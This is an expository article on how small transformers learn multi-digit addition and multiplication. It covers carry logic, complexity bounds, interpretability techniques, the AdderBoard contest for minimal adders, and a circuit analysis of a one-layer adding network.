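# How small transformers learn to add and multiply multi-digit numbers

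## Digits, carries and how a transformer is trained on arithmetic

A transformer is a kind of neural network, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these weights gradually, using examples. Transformers underlie today's large language models, but researchers also train much smaller ones, starting from random weights, only on written sums and products. Such a network receives a line of characters like 555+448= and has to continue it with 1003. Nobody builds rules of arithmetic into it, so any procedure it uses comes from training.

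Addition and multiplication suit this research because anyone can compute the right answer to any question, and schools teach at least one exact procedure for reaching it. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) point out in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* that for most tasks nobody knows the correct algorithm, so it is hard to tell whether an account of a network's internal workings is correct or just plausible. They also caution that a trained network may use a valid procedure different from the one a person would write down.

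### Adding column by column

A digit's place decides its value. The 8 in 448 counts units, the 4 beside it tens and the other 4 hundreds. A column is the set of all digits with the same place value, and the numbering runs from the right, so that column 0 holds the units, column 1 the tens and column 2 the hundreds. Let $a_k$ and $b_k$ be the two numbers' digits in column $k$, and let $r_{k-1}$ be the carry into it, the amount that the next lower column passes up. Then

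$t_k = a_k + b_k + r_{k-1}$

gives the column's total. The answer digit is $t_k \bmod 10$, the last digit of the total, and the new carry is $r_k = \lfloor t_k / 10 \rfloor$, the number of whole tens in it. Nothing enters column 0, so $r_{-1} = 0$. The total cannot exceed 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, which means that the carry in two-number addition is always 0 or 1.

In most columns, the two digits alone decide whether a carry goes out. If they sum to 10 or more, the column generates a carry whatever comes in from the right. If they sum to 8 or less, the column blocks, because even with an incoming 1 the total is at most 9. If they sum to exactly 9, the column propagates whatever it receives, so the outcome depends on the columns to its right. These terms come from the design of electronic adders, where engineers sort columns this way so that the circuit doesn't have to wait for a carry to pass through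 one column at a time. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 generate, 10 propagate and 45 block, so these are also the percentage chances for a column of random digits.

The sum 555 + 448 shows why the propagating tenth of digit pairs causes so much trouble. In column 0, 5 + 8 = 13, so the answer digit is 3 and a 1 is carried. In column 1, 5 + 4 = 9, and the incoming 1 makes 10, so the answer digit is 0 and another 1 is carried. The same happens in column 2, and the last carry becomes the leading 1 of 1003. A carry that passes through one or more propagating columns is called a carry cascade, and this one starts in the units and runs through every column. Changing the 8 to a 4 changes every digit of the answer, since 555 + 444 = 0999. Long cascades are rare with random digits, so they are easy to miss in testing.

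A network can work out the carries without going from right to left. Quirke and colleagues give each column one of three labels: 1 if it generates a carry, 0 if it blocks one, and U, for uncertain, if it propagates one. In column 0 a sum of 9 is labelled 0, because no carry can arrive there. Two neighbouring labels combine into the higher column's label, unless that label is U, in which case they combine into the lower column's. For 555 + 448, the labels from the highest column down are U, U and 1. The first two combine into U, and U and 1 combine into 1, so the top column sends out a carry. For 555 + 444 the labels are U, U and 0, which combine into 0, so it sends out no carry. The grouping doesn't affect the result, so a network can start with any neighbouring pair or combine several pairs at once.

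### Multiplying column by column

Long multiplication starts from partial products, each of them one digit of the first number times one digit of the second. Digit $a_i$ stands for $a_i \times 10^i$ and $b_j$ for $b_j \times 10^j$, so their product belongs in column $i + j$. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write the column rule like this. First add up the partial products of the column,

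$s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j$,

and then add the incoming carry to get the running column total, $t_k = s_k + r_{k-1}$. From here on the rule is the same as for addition: the answer digit is $t_k \bmod 10$ and the next carry is $\lfloor t_k / 10 \rfloor$.

We can compute 12 × 34 column by column. Column 0 has one partial product, 2 × 4 = 8, so the answer digit is 8 and the carry is 0. Column 1 has two, 1 × 4 and 2 × 3, which add up to 10, so the answer digit is 0 and the carry is 1. Column 2 has 1 × 3 = 3, and adding the carry gives 4. The product is 408. Children learn at school to get the same number by adding rows, 48 + 360, but the column form shows more clearly what each digit of the answer depends on.

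The answer digit in column $k$ depends on every partial product with $i + j \le k$. Those in column $k$ contribute directly, and those in lower columns contribute through the carry. Multiplying two four-digit numbers involves 16 partial products and gives up to eight answer digits. The table lists the counts and the largest possible totals, which occur in 9999 × 9999 = 99,980,001.

| Column | Partial products in the column | Partial products the answer digit depends on | Running column total in 9999 × 9999 | Carry out |
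|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 81 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 170 | 17 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 260 | 26 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 350 | 35 |
| 4 | 3 | 13 | 278 | 27 |
| 5 | 2 | 15 | 189 | 18 |
| 6 | 1 | 16 | 99 | 9 |
| 7 | 0 | 16 | 9 | 0 |

The carry can reach 35, so the labels 0, 1 and U are no longer enough. The running column total can replace them because, as Bai and colleagues point out, it determines both the answer digit and everything the higher columns need from the lower ones.

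Dependence in this strict sense does not determine how hard a digit is to compute. The units digit takes one multiplication. The highest digit depends on all 16 partial products, but the leading digits of the two numbers limit it to a narrow range. For example, if both numbers begin with 9, the product lies between 81,000,000 and 99,980,001, so it must start with 8 or 9. The middle digits are harder because they depend on several partial products and the leading digits do not narrow them down in this way.

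### What a transformer computes

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, the units that text is split into, and computes a probability for each possible next token. In the arithmetic studies, each digit and each sign is one token, so the question 555+448= is eight tokens long. Quirke and colleagues use a vocabulary of the ten digits and the signs +, −, =, * and /.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives in full the usual account, which this section follows. The network replaces each token with a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers that it has learned for that token, and combines this with information about the token's position in the row. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, whose components each take their input from it and add their output to it. The vector at each position therefore accumulates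 the outputs of all earlier components, and this running sum is called the residual stream.

A layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads. At each position, a head computes a score for that position and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and adds to the residual stream a weighted sum of (linearly transformed) vectors from those positions. In a sum, for example, a head at the equals sign might put half its weight on each of the two hundreds digits, and the vector at the equals sign would then hold a mixture of both. Quirke and Barez (2023) stress in *Understanding Addition In Transformers* that attention heads are the only components that move information from one position to another. The second part, the feed-forward layer or MLP (multilayer perceptron), acts on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a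 non-linear function to every entry and multiplies by another matrix. Researchers often treat it as a kind of memory in which the first matrix detects patterns and the second supplies the output for each one. Given a mixture of a 5 and an 8, an MLP could supply the digit 3.

After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

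In this design, a head can read only its own position and earlier ones, so nothing computed at the first number's digits can depend on the second number. The number of layers is also fixed, and small in the networks discussed here, so a calculation that must be done in sequence can take only a few steps per token. Quirke and Barez analyse a single layer with three heads, and Bai and colleagues study two layers with four heads. The standard network in Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, has six layers with six heads each and about 10.6 million parameters.

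Small transformers learn arithmetic by training to predict the next token, as large language models do. The loss at each answer position is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the correct digit. The loss is 2.3 if the network spreads the probability evenly over the ten digits, and 0.01 if it gives the correct digit a probability of 0.99. The training program averages the loss over the tokens, computes how a small change in each weight would alter the average, and adjusts all the weights in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this for many thousands of batches of questions. Some groups use a fixed set of examples, while others, including Quirke and colleagues, generate new questions at every step.

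During training, the network's input includes the correct earlier digits of the answer. In a test, the network produces one digit at a time, and the program appends each digit to the input before the network predicts the next one, so an early mistake remains in the input for all later digits.

### Highest digit first, or units first

People write numbers with the highest digit first, and a network trained on plain answers has to produce them in that order, which is awkward for addition. If the format pads answers to a fixed length, the first answer digit of a sum is the carry out of the highest column. That digit is 1 in 555+448= and 0 in 555+444=, though the two questions differ only in the token just before the equals sign. The network therefore has to work out the whole chain of carries before it produces its first digit. Lee and colleagues state as a general lemma that any procedure that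 outputs the digits of a sum from the highest down must have access to all digits of both numbers from its first output onwards.

The later digits are somewhat easier because the answer so far contains information about the carries. Comparing an answer digit with the two digits above it shows whether that column received a carry from the column to its right. When the column to the right propagates, its answer digit is 0 if it sent a carry and 9 if it didn't.

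Reversed answers begin with the units digit, so 555+448= is followed by 3001. A second lemma of Lee and colleagues shows that each answer digit can then be computed from only the two digits in its column and the carry from the previous column. The network doesn't write the carry down, but it can work it out from nearby tokens. If the previous column's digits sum to 10 or more, there was a carry, and if they sum to 8 or less, there was none. If they sum to 9, the answer digit just written is 0 if there was a carry and 9 if there wasn't. The network can therefore handle the cascade of carries in 555 + 448 one step at a time, with each step using only a few tokens and a full run of the network.

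Reversing the digits helps less with multiplication. The answer digit in a column shows only the last digit of the running column total, so totals of 350 and 170 both give a 0. The carry, 35 or 17, does not appear in the tokens, so the network has to rebuild it from the partial products or hold it in the residual stream. Bai and colleagues write both the factors and the product with the units digit first, so their networks don't have to predict the highest digit first, but the carries are still hidden.

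### Right answers, and how a network reaches them

Researchers score such networks in two ways. Exact-match accuracy is the share of questions with every answer digit right. Digit accuracy is the share of individual answer digits that are right, and it can be high even when hardly any complete answer is correct. One network that Bai and colleagues trained on four-digit multiplication got about 81% of digits right but only about 1% of products. If each of the eight digits had an independent 81% chance of being right, about 19% of products would be correct, so digit accuracy is a poor guide to exact-match accuracy. Digit accuracy also mixes columns of very different difficulty. The leading digit of a padded sum is always 0 or 1, so random guessing gets it right half the time. Neither score shows which questions fail, and a network that fails only on long carry cascades can score close to 100%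 on random questions.

A network that adds accurately may have learned a procedure or memorized a list of answers. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that imitates intelligence by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, contrast such lookup with what they call principled understanding, in which a network stops relying on memorized facts and develops a compact circuit that connects them. Five-digit addition has 100,000 × 100,000, or ten billion, possible questions. Quirke and Barez trained on 1.8 million of them, fewer than one in five thousand, and networks with some ten million parameters cannot store the answers to the rest. If such a network is almost always right on new questions, it computes the answers. The argument is weaker for shorter numbers, because three-digit addition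 has only a million questions and one-digit addition a hundred.

But the counting argument doesn't show that a network has learned a fully general method. A network can store small tables, such as the sums of the 100 digit pairs, and combine their entries correctly in most cases but not all. It can compute every answer with a method that follows a carry through one propagating column but fails at two. It can also make no errors on the lengths it trained on and fail beyond them, so Lee and colleagues describe what their networks learned as a mapping tied to the trained lengths, which is more than memorization but less than a flexible algorithm. "The network has learned addition" can therefore mean several things. At its weakest, it means that the network answers unseen random questions correctly. A stronger claim is that it also handles rare carry patterns or longer numbers, which tests can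 check too. The claim that its internal steps match those of a particular procedure needs evidence from inside the network.

### Ablation, activation patching and probing

Three techniques supply most of that evidence. Ablation replaces the output of one component, such as an attention head at one position, and records what the network then gets wrong. The replacement may be zero or, more often, the component's average output over many questions. If the network starts answering wrongly, it needed the component. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* that the replacement can itself cause the damage by putting the network into a state that never occurred in training. Their example is a component whose outputs lie on a circle, so that their average is the centre, which is not on the circle. Ablation can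 also make important components look unimportant, because if two heads do the same work, removing either one may change little.

Activation patching is more selective, because the replacement comes from the same network's run on another question. To find where a network represents the carry in 555+448=, a researcher can run the network on that question and save its internal values. She then runs it on 555+444= and replaces a single value, such as the output of one head at the equals sign, with the saved one. If the first answer digit switches from 0 to 1, that output contains the information that distinguishes the two questions. A good control is 555+447=, whose units also generate a carry, so patching between it and 555+448= should not change the first digit.

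Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of copying matters. Copying a component's output from a run with the behaviour into a run without it tests whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether the network needs the component to keep the behaviour. The results can differ. For example, one head might register whether the tens digits sum to 9, and another whether the units digits produce a carry. Both conditions hold in 55 + 45 = 100, and neither holds in 51 + 31 = 82. If either head's output alone is copied from the first sum into the second, the hundreds digit stays 0, because a cascade requires both conditions. If either is copied from the second sum into the first, the carry into the hundreds disappears. A researcher who tried only the first direction would conclude that neither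 head mattered. Heimersheim and Nanda also point out that a patching result holds only for the kinds of question used in the experiment, so a test on random sums with hardly any cascades gives very little evidence about cascades.

To probe a network without changing it, a researcher collects its internal vectors on many questions and fits a simple model, often a linear one, that predicts some quantity from those vectors. Bai and colleagues do this for the running column total at each answer position and measure the prediction error. A small error on new questions means that a simple calculation can extract the quantity from the vectors, but not that the rest of the network uses it. Beckmann and Queloz hold that the network uses a quantity only if it plays a causal role in producing the behaviour. The way to test this is to change the quantity and check whether the answer changes as the arithmetic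 requires.

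## Transformers with hand-set weights and the smallest trained adders

A transformer can get arithmetic wrong because no setting of its weights gives the right answers, or because such settings exist but training never reaches them. Complexity theory bears on the first possibility, and for ten-digit addition several people have shown that suitable weights exist by setting them by hand.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

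Theorists compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of gates whose inputs and outputs are 0s and 1s. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) gives the usual definition of TC⁰, the class that matters here. Its circuits consist of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, where a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A gate may have any number of inputs. The number of gates may grow no faster than some polynomial in the input length $n$, and the number of layers must be the same for every $n$.

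Addition fits into such a circuit because the circuit can compute all the carries at once. Column $k$ sends out a carry exactly when some column $j \le k$ generates one and all columns from $j+1$ to $k$ propagate it. One AND gate can check this for each $j$, and a single OR gate combines the checks. Longer numbers need more gates but no more layers.

Multiplication is harder, because a column can hold as many partial products as the numbers have digits, and the circuit has to add them all at once. *Constant-Depth and Subcubic-Size Threshold Circuits for Matrix Multiplication* (2020) describes a circuit that adds any quantity of numbers in two layers of threshold gates, which compare a weighted sum of their inputs with a fixed value. In decimal, such a circuit would compare the total with every multiple of 10 at the same time. A total of 35 passes 10, 20 and 30 but not 40, so the carry is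 3. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* lists both adding $n$ numbers and multiplying two numbers among the operations in that class.

According to *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a TC⁰ circuit can reproduce one forward pass of a transformer if the number of layers is fixed, the context length is at most polynomial in $n$, and the transformer's numbers have $O(\log n)$ bits. *Let Me Think!* (2025) cites a version for softmax attention in which the circuit matches the transformer's output to within an extremely small error.

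This theorem gives an upper bound on what transformers with a fixed number of layers can compute. It implies that a fixed number of layers does not by itself rule out addition or multiplication, but it doesn't provide a transformer that does either. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) gives a proof in the other direction, in which a transformer computes the gates of a threshold circuit one layer after another, with pause tokens (filler tokens without content) as extra room for the calculation. All these results concern what happens as $n$ grows, so they don't determine how many layers or weights are needed for ten digits.

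The assumption about precision matters. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a transformer whose numbers have a constant number of bits belongs to a weaker class, AC⁰, whose circuits have no majority gates, and cannot count on long enough inputs. Multiplication requires counting, as in 1101 × 1111 = 1,223,211, where the middle digit, 3, is the number of 1s in 1101. Putting zeros between the digits makes room for larger counts, so this works at any length. A constant-precision transformer must therefore fail on products of long enough numbers. The argument doesn't apply to addition, because the carry rule above uses only AND and OR gates.

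### The AdderBoard challenge

In February 2026 the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to each train the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. Claude Code's model had 6,080 parameters and Codex's had 1,644. He then opened the task to everyone as a contest called AdderBoard.

An entry must get at least 99% of 10,000 random held-out sums right, and the checking program also tests ten edge cases, such as carry cascades of maximum length. The network must have at least one self-attention layer and write the answer one digit at a time. The surrounding code may not pair up digits or keep track of carries. Papailiopoulos suggests a simple test of this rule, which is that the same code should work for a different task when only the weights change. In the trained category, a general-purpose algorithm must find the weights from data.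 In the hand-coded category, the entrant sets them, which proves that the architecture can represent addition whether or not training would find such weights.

A model can clear the 99% bar without handling long cascades, because random sums seldom contain them. Liu, in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, considered a rule that looks at only three columns, with weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and put its accuracy at 99.5%, which seems to be the rate for single digits. A column goes wrong if the two columns below it propagate and a carry reaches them. This happens about once in 200 columns, so the rule would get about 4% of ten-digit sums wrong and miss the bar. A rule that looked at four columns would clear it. Liu's trained 181-parameter network uses short convolutions (fixed weights over neighbouring positions) in place of attention, so AdderBoard's rules exclude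 it.

### Holding the whole total as one number

The blog post *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* explains a hand-coded, two-layer design in detail. The model outputs the sum highest digit first, and the numbers are padded with zeros, so 7650676663+0149460439= is followed by 07800137102.

The network first needs the place value of each digit. It gets this from ALiBi, a method that lowers an attention score in proportion to the distance between two positions. With a slope of ln 10, each further step divides the attention weight by 10. Heads that look back to the start token, the plus sign or the equals sign therefore produce a scale that falls tenfold from one digit to the next and starts again after each sign. Ordinary softmax would spoil this, because its weights must add up to 1, and a lone token to look at would get full weight at any distance. The builder uses a variant,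 softmax1, which adds 1 to the denominator:

$\dfrac{e^{x_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{x_j}}$

He or she also subtracts 30 from the scores. The 1 then dominates the denominator, and the decay is almost exactly tenfold per position.

The network multiplies each digit by its scale to get the digit's contribution to the sum. A head that attends equally to all positions then averages these contributions. This average is the sum divided by the number of positions, so the network also divides the quantities it later compares with the total by that number. After the equals sign the scale is negative, so each answer digit the network writes is subtracted from the total, leaving the part of the answer still to be written.

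To read off the next digit, the network divides the remaining amount by the current place value and chooses the digit $d$ for which $d + 0.5$ is closest to the result. In the example, the second answer digit counts billions and the remaining amount is 7.800 billion. The closest candidate is 7.5, so the digit is 7. That leaves 800,137,102, or 8.001 in units of a hundred million. This is slightly closer to 8.5 (0.499 away) than to 7.5 (0.501 away), so the digit is 8. At the final digit, the remaining amount is always exactly halfway between two candidates, so the builder has to add a correction that rounds it up.

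This procedure has no carry step. The network holds the whole total as an ordinary number in a single activation, so a sum whose carries would cascade through ten columns is no harder than any other. That activation needs about eleven decimal digits of precision, and the usual 32-bit format holds about seven. Near eight billion, neighbouring 32-bit numbers lie 512 apart, so the network could not tell 7,999,999,999 from 8,000,000,000, two totals that differ in every digit after the leading zero. The builder therefore uses double precision. The number of bits needed grows in proportion to the length of the numbers, whereas the theorem of Merrill and Sabharwal allows only logarithmic growth, so the design works at ten digits but does not extend to numbers of any length.

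### Five numbers and a carry

A much smaller design, with one layer, two heads and five parameters, keeps track of carries and writes the units digit first. Ganesan (2026) reports in *Infinity Machine* that an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 worked out the design from the contest rules in eight minutes and set its weights by hand.

One head averages the two digits of the current column. The other reads the previous column and computes $(s - o)/3$, where $s$ is the sum of that column's two digits and $o$ is its answer digit. The difference $s - o$ is 0 or −1 if that column sent out no carry and 10 or 9 if it did. This holds for propagating columns too, where the difference is 9 with a carry and 0 without one. A steep gate with its threshold between the two cases turns the result into a 0 or a 1. The network represents digits as angles, a tenth of a turn apart, so a sum of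 13 points in the same direction as 3, and the output is the digit whose angle is closest. The network never has to hold more than the sum of a few digits, so longer numbers don't require more precision.

The five parameters are the angle of one step, the sharpness of attention, the sharpness and threshold of the gate, and a factor of 2 that turns the average of two digits into their sum. The network got all 10,010 sums right on each of three test sets, generated with different random seeds. With randomized weights, it got none right.

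### What counts as a parameter

These small parameter counts depend heavily on the counting rule. AdderBoard counts a value once even if the network uses it in several places, and it leaves out fixed sinusoidal position codes. The builder of the double-precision adder counts 95 parameters if every non-zero matrix entry is included, 36 if identity matrices are excluded, and about 12 after some further savings and without the embeddings. AdderBoard lists a network of this design at 36. *About the Addition Competition*, the rules of a rival contest run by the investment firm Paradigm, is stricter and counts frozen parameters and most stored arrays that training never changes.

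In a later session, Ganesan's agents cut the five-parameter network to one parameter by writing the other four numbers into the program as constants. The agents noted that a reviewer could object to this. A stricter count, which includes constants that act as weights, brought the total back to five. Ganesan likewise gives the previous record for hand-coded adders as 6 parameters if a disputed entry counts and 10 if it doesn't.

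Even the strict count leaves out design choices that encode much of the method for addition. The position code in the five-parameter network repeats every 11 positions, the same as the spacing between matching digits in its input, and the comparison of angles builds arithmetic modulo 10 into the output. The parameter count of a hand-coded entry therefore partly reflects how much of the method its designer moved from the weights into the architecture.

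### Training 57 parameters

The smallest trained network, described in *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026), has one layer, one head and 57 parameters, and it got all 10,010 test sums right. The write-up names the AI model Claude as co-author. In the project's code repository, Zarechnev (username evindor) calls the write-up a weekend project and not a real scientific paper, so its claims have had less scrutiny than those of the theory papers.

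The network reads and writes numbers with the units digit first. Its residual stream has five entries, two for the digit and three for the position. The ten digits lie on an arc of a circle, so encoding them takes three parameters (radius, starting angle and step) instead of the 20 a table would need. The same ten-parameter matrix prepares the digits for attention, carries the output of the feed-forward layer back into the residual stream, and converts the final vector into digit scores. The feed-forward layer has two hidden units, which detect carries. With only one, the network got 60% of tokens right.

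Zarechnev started from another entrant's network of 242 parameters and reduced it in twelve steps, guided mostly by the trained weights. For example, when two parameters of the ellipse that held the digits came out almost equal, he replaced the ellipse with a circle. Ten more numbers in the final network stay frozen at their starting values, and a count by Paradigm's rules could include them.

Accuracy rose abruptly during training, a pattern known as grokking. For about the first 20,000 steps, the networks got 50 to 70% of tokens right but hardly any complete sums. Then the share of correct sums jumped to over 90% within a few thousand steps. Whether this happened depended on the seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights and training questions. In the early experiments with 75-parameter networks, only about one seed in ten succeeded.

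The most helpful change was to the training examples. Zarechnev had made 30% of them carry-heavy to give the networks enough long carry cascades, and removed these examples once the network got more than 90% of tokens right. At higher shares, this caused a cycle in which accuracy fell without the extra carries, the program restored them, and accuracy rose until they were removed again. The new schedule starts with 80% carry-heavy examples and steadily reduces the share to zero between fixed training steps (15,000 and 45,000 for the 57-parameter network), regardless of accuracy. With such a schedule, all three seeds succeeded at 74 parameters.

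The claim that success rose from about 10% to 100% of seeds rests on three successful seeds. Three successes would be very unlikely if the rate were still 10%, so the change did help. But a method that works half the time would also succeed on all three seeds one time in eight. The comparison also changes the share of carry-heavy examples, the rule for withdrawing them, and one parameter of the network all at once. For 57 parameters, the repository lists a single successful seed.

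### The gap between hand-set and trained networks

| Network | Weights | Parameters | Test sums right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's starting point | trained | 6,080 | 100% |
| Codex's starting point | trained | 1,644 | 99.04% |
| Smallest trained entry listed on AdderBoard | trained | 62 | 100% |
| Zarechnev | trained | 57 | 100% |
| Double-precision adder | hand-set | 36 | 100% |
| Smallest hand-coded entry listed on AdderBoard | hand-set | 10 | 100% |
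| Ganesan | hand-set | 5 | 100% |

Zarechnev compares his network with hand-coded ones of 36 to 40 parameters and attributes the 1.43 ratio in parameter count to having to discover the solution by training. The ratio rises to 5.7 against the 10-parameter entry and 11.4 against the five-parameter one. Because it changes with each new hand-coded entry, it can't be a property of training. The records for hand-coded and trained networks are both upper limits on the minimum size, since nobody has shown that smaller networks are impossible.

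The smallest trained adders have also shrunk far more than people expected. Papailiopoulos notes that several researchers saw accuracy collapse below about 800 parameters, but trained networks with less than a tenth of that now get every test sum right. Similarly, Zarechnev found that sharing one set of normalization weights between three places failed when the residual stream had six entries (61.5% accuracy) but worked when it had five. A failed training run is therefore weak evidence that a network is too small.

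Still, some of the gap probably exists because the hand-set solutions have features that gradient descent handles badly. A very steep gate hardly responds to small changes in its inputs, so training gets almost no signal about how to adjust it. Liu found that weights in the ratio 1:10:100 are hard to learn and that some units can go dead, meaning they output zero and stop learning. The builder of the double-precision adder doubts that training could find that design, partly because its output scores are so large and partly because almost nobody trains in double precision.

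If training fails, a construction can rule out the explanation that the architecture cannot represent the answer, but it doesn't show whether training will find a solution. Multiplication also has compact solutions, including a rule with 321 parameters, yet small transformers trained only on questions and answers tend not to learn it. A construction also doesn't show which method a trained network uses. The double-precision adder has no carries, while the five-parameter network infers each carry from the digit it has just written. Zarechnev first describes his networks as predicting carries by looking ahead at the input digits, reasoning that earlier answer digits aren't available yet. But those digits are available when the units digit is written first, and he later reports that the 57-parameter network passes its carries along through its own output.

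## Circuit analysis of the first small networks trained to add

To find out which method a trained network uses, Quirke and Barez examined the internal calculations of a small transformer that adds five-digit numbers. They published the work in 2023 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already worked out how a one-layer transformer does modular addition, in which only the remainder after division by a fixed number counts. That transformer turned the numbers into rotations around a circle. But modular addition has no columns, so it could not show how a network handles carries.

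Quirke and Barez studied a network with one layer and three attention heads. It reads a question such as 12345+13682= and writes the answer highest digit first, padded to six digits (here, 026027). They report 1.8 million training questions in the main text but about 1.5 million in an appendix. The question generator produced extra carry cascades.

### Five sub-tasks

Quirke and Barez first listed five sub-tasks that any correct procedure for addition has to perform. Three concern a single column. The base sum is the last digit of the two digits' sum, so 5 and 8 give 3. "Make a carry" identifies columns whose digits sum to 10 or more, and "digits sum to 9" identifies columns that will pass on a carry they receive. The other two sub-tasks link neighbouring columns. "Use a carry" adds 1 to the base sum if the next lower column makes a carry. "Pass a carry through a 9" sends a carry to the next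 higher column from a column whose digits sum to 9, if the column below makes one.

They used the list of sub-tasks to decide what to look for inside the network. During training, the loss for each answer digit fell separately, which suggested that the network handles the columns largely in parallel. But a search guided by a list can miss methods that are not on it. For example, the double-precision adder holds the whole total as one number and has no component for any of these sub-tasks.

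### The thousands digit, step by step

Quirke and Barez plotted the attention each head gives to each token. From the equals sign onwards, each head attends mostly to the two digits of one column and moves one column to the right with every new token. This appears in the plot as a staircase across the digits of each number. The three heads are one column apart, so together they cover three neighbouring columns at any position.

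In 12345 + 13682 = 26027, three heads and the MLP compute the thousands digit. One head, which we can call the base head, reads the thousands digits, 2 and 3, and supplies the base sum, 5. The near head reads the hundreds digits, 3 and 6, and distinguishes three cases: a carry, a sum of exactly 9, or neither. Here the sum is 9. The far head reads the tens digits, 4 and 8, and distinguishes only between a carry and no carry. Here there is a carry. The MLP combines the three results. Because the hundreds digits sum to 9, the carry from the tens passes through to the thousands, making that digit 5 + 1 = 6. In 12345 + 13642, the tens digits are 4 and 4, so no carry arrives and the thousands digit stays 5.

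There are 60 combinations of the ten base sums, three cases for the near column and two for the far one, and each combination has one correct answer digit. The network computes the hundreds digit the same way. The tens and units digits need only part of the method, because they have fewer columns below them.

This method checks for carries only in the two columns to the right of the digit being computed. In 12345 + 13655 = 26000, the carry starts in the units and passes through two columns that sum to 9. The far head detects no carry in the tens, so the method gives 5 for the thousands digit instead of 6. Quirke and Barez predicted from their analysis that loss would be high on such sums, and then confirmed it. When Quirke and colleagues later retrained a one-layer network of this kind, it got about 1.3% of random sums wrong.

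One error that Quirke and colleagues report does not fit the 60-case method. For 555 + 446 = 1001, the method should produce 0001. It misses the leading 1, but the carry into the hundreds passes through only one 9, which the near and far heads should handle. The reported answer is 0901, which is exactly what a network produces if it uses only the base sums and the carry made in the next lower column. Quirke and colleagues also describe the one-layer network as working this way, whereas Quirke and Barez found low loss on sums such as 45 + 55, where a carry passes through a single 9. The two networks may differ, or the far head may contribute less than the 2023 account claims.

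### When the calculation starts

Quirke and Barez also tested which token positions the network uses for its computation. They overwrote its internal vector at one position at a time and measured the loss. Overwriting any of the eleven positions before the equals sign left the loss at 0.07. At the equals sign and the five positions after it, the loss rose to between 0.32 and 1.18, and each position mainly affected the answer digit that the network was about to write. They concluded that the network starts its computation late and finishes it quickly, and they suggested that such a compact method may be easier to train.

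A one-layer transformer can't use anything it computes before the equals sign to produce the answer. Its attention heads read the vectors that enter the layer, which contain only the tokens and their positions. Anything the network computes at the digits of the second number comes out of the layer after the heads have read, so it can't reach the answer. An experiment that measures when the calculation starts would therefore give the same timing on a network with random weights. A second layer makes an earlier start possible, and Quirke and colleagues found that their two-layer networks do part of the work before the equals sign.

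### What the ablations tested

The strongest evidence concerns the base head. On sums without carries, replacing its output with the average raised the loss to 3.7, while doing the same to either other head raised it only from 0.05 to 0.08. An appendix gives different figures (4.7 for the base head, 0.016 and 0.062 for the others) but the same ranking. A loss of 3.7 is worse than the 2.3 from guessing evenly among the ten digits, so without its base head the network puts most of its probability on wrong digits.

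These figures are weak evidence about the near and far heads, because a head that signals carries should hardly matter on sums without carries. Quirke and Barez report that, for the thousands digit, the base head has the largest effect, the near head a smaller one and the far head very little. This fits their account, since with random digits the near column makes a carry 45% of the time. The far column changes the answer only if the near column sums to 9 and the far column makes a carry, which happens about 4.5% of the time. But the far head would also have very little effect if it did nothing useful.

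Quirke and Barez assume that the MLP stores the 60-entry table. They argue that it is large enough to do so, but acknowledge that they have not proved this experimentally. Activation patching could test part of the assumption. Copying the near head's output from a sum where the hundreds add up to 9 into one where they add up to 8 should raise the thousands digit if the far head signals a carry, and leave it unchanged otherwise. Quirke and colleagues later identified the carry that passes through several columns as the part that earlier analyses had not causally confirmed.

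The account also leaves out the top two answer digits, including the leading 0 or 1, which is the hardest to predict. The network predicts this leading digit at the equals sign, where all three heads are active, although the method for the thousands digit would not require all three. Quirke and Barez assume that the network uses the extra capacity for a better method there, but they did not work out what it is.

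They also chose the number of heads for clarity. Networks with two or four heads learned the task too, but with two heads, a single head covered several columns, and with four, two heads followed the same staircase and seemed to share one task. The clear split of tasks among the three heads is therefore partly a result of the choice of network. To check that the method was not specific to one training run, they trained a second one-layer network with a different random seed, a different optimizer and a plus sign before the answer. It had the same attention pattern and the same weakness on cascades. An automated search found the same sub-tasks in this network but could not identify the purpose of some components.

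### Kruthoff's two-layer network

*Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) adds a second layer and uses encoders, which are transformers whose heads can read every position, including later ones. The input is two three-digit numbers followed by three equals signs, and the network outputs one answer digit at each equals sign, all at once. Kruthoff used only the 500,500 problems whose answers are below 1,000 and trained on 30% of them. One-layer encoders did not learn the task perfectly, but all six two-layer networks, trained from different random starting weights, reached perfect accuracy.

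In the first layer, a digit's position attends to the digit with the same place value in the other number, and the residual stream lets the position combine both digits. When Kruthoff removed the residual stream's contribution, average accuracy fell to 13%. This is weak evidence for any particular method of addition, because the same change would damage almost any transformer. He then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. After the first layer, the main direction separated columns whose digits sum to 10 or more from the rest, and another separated columns that sum to 9.

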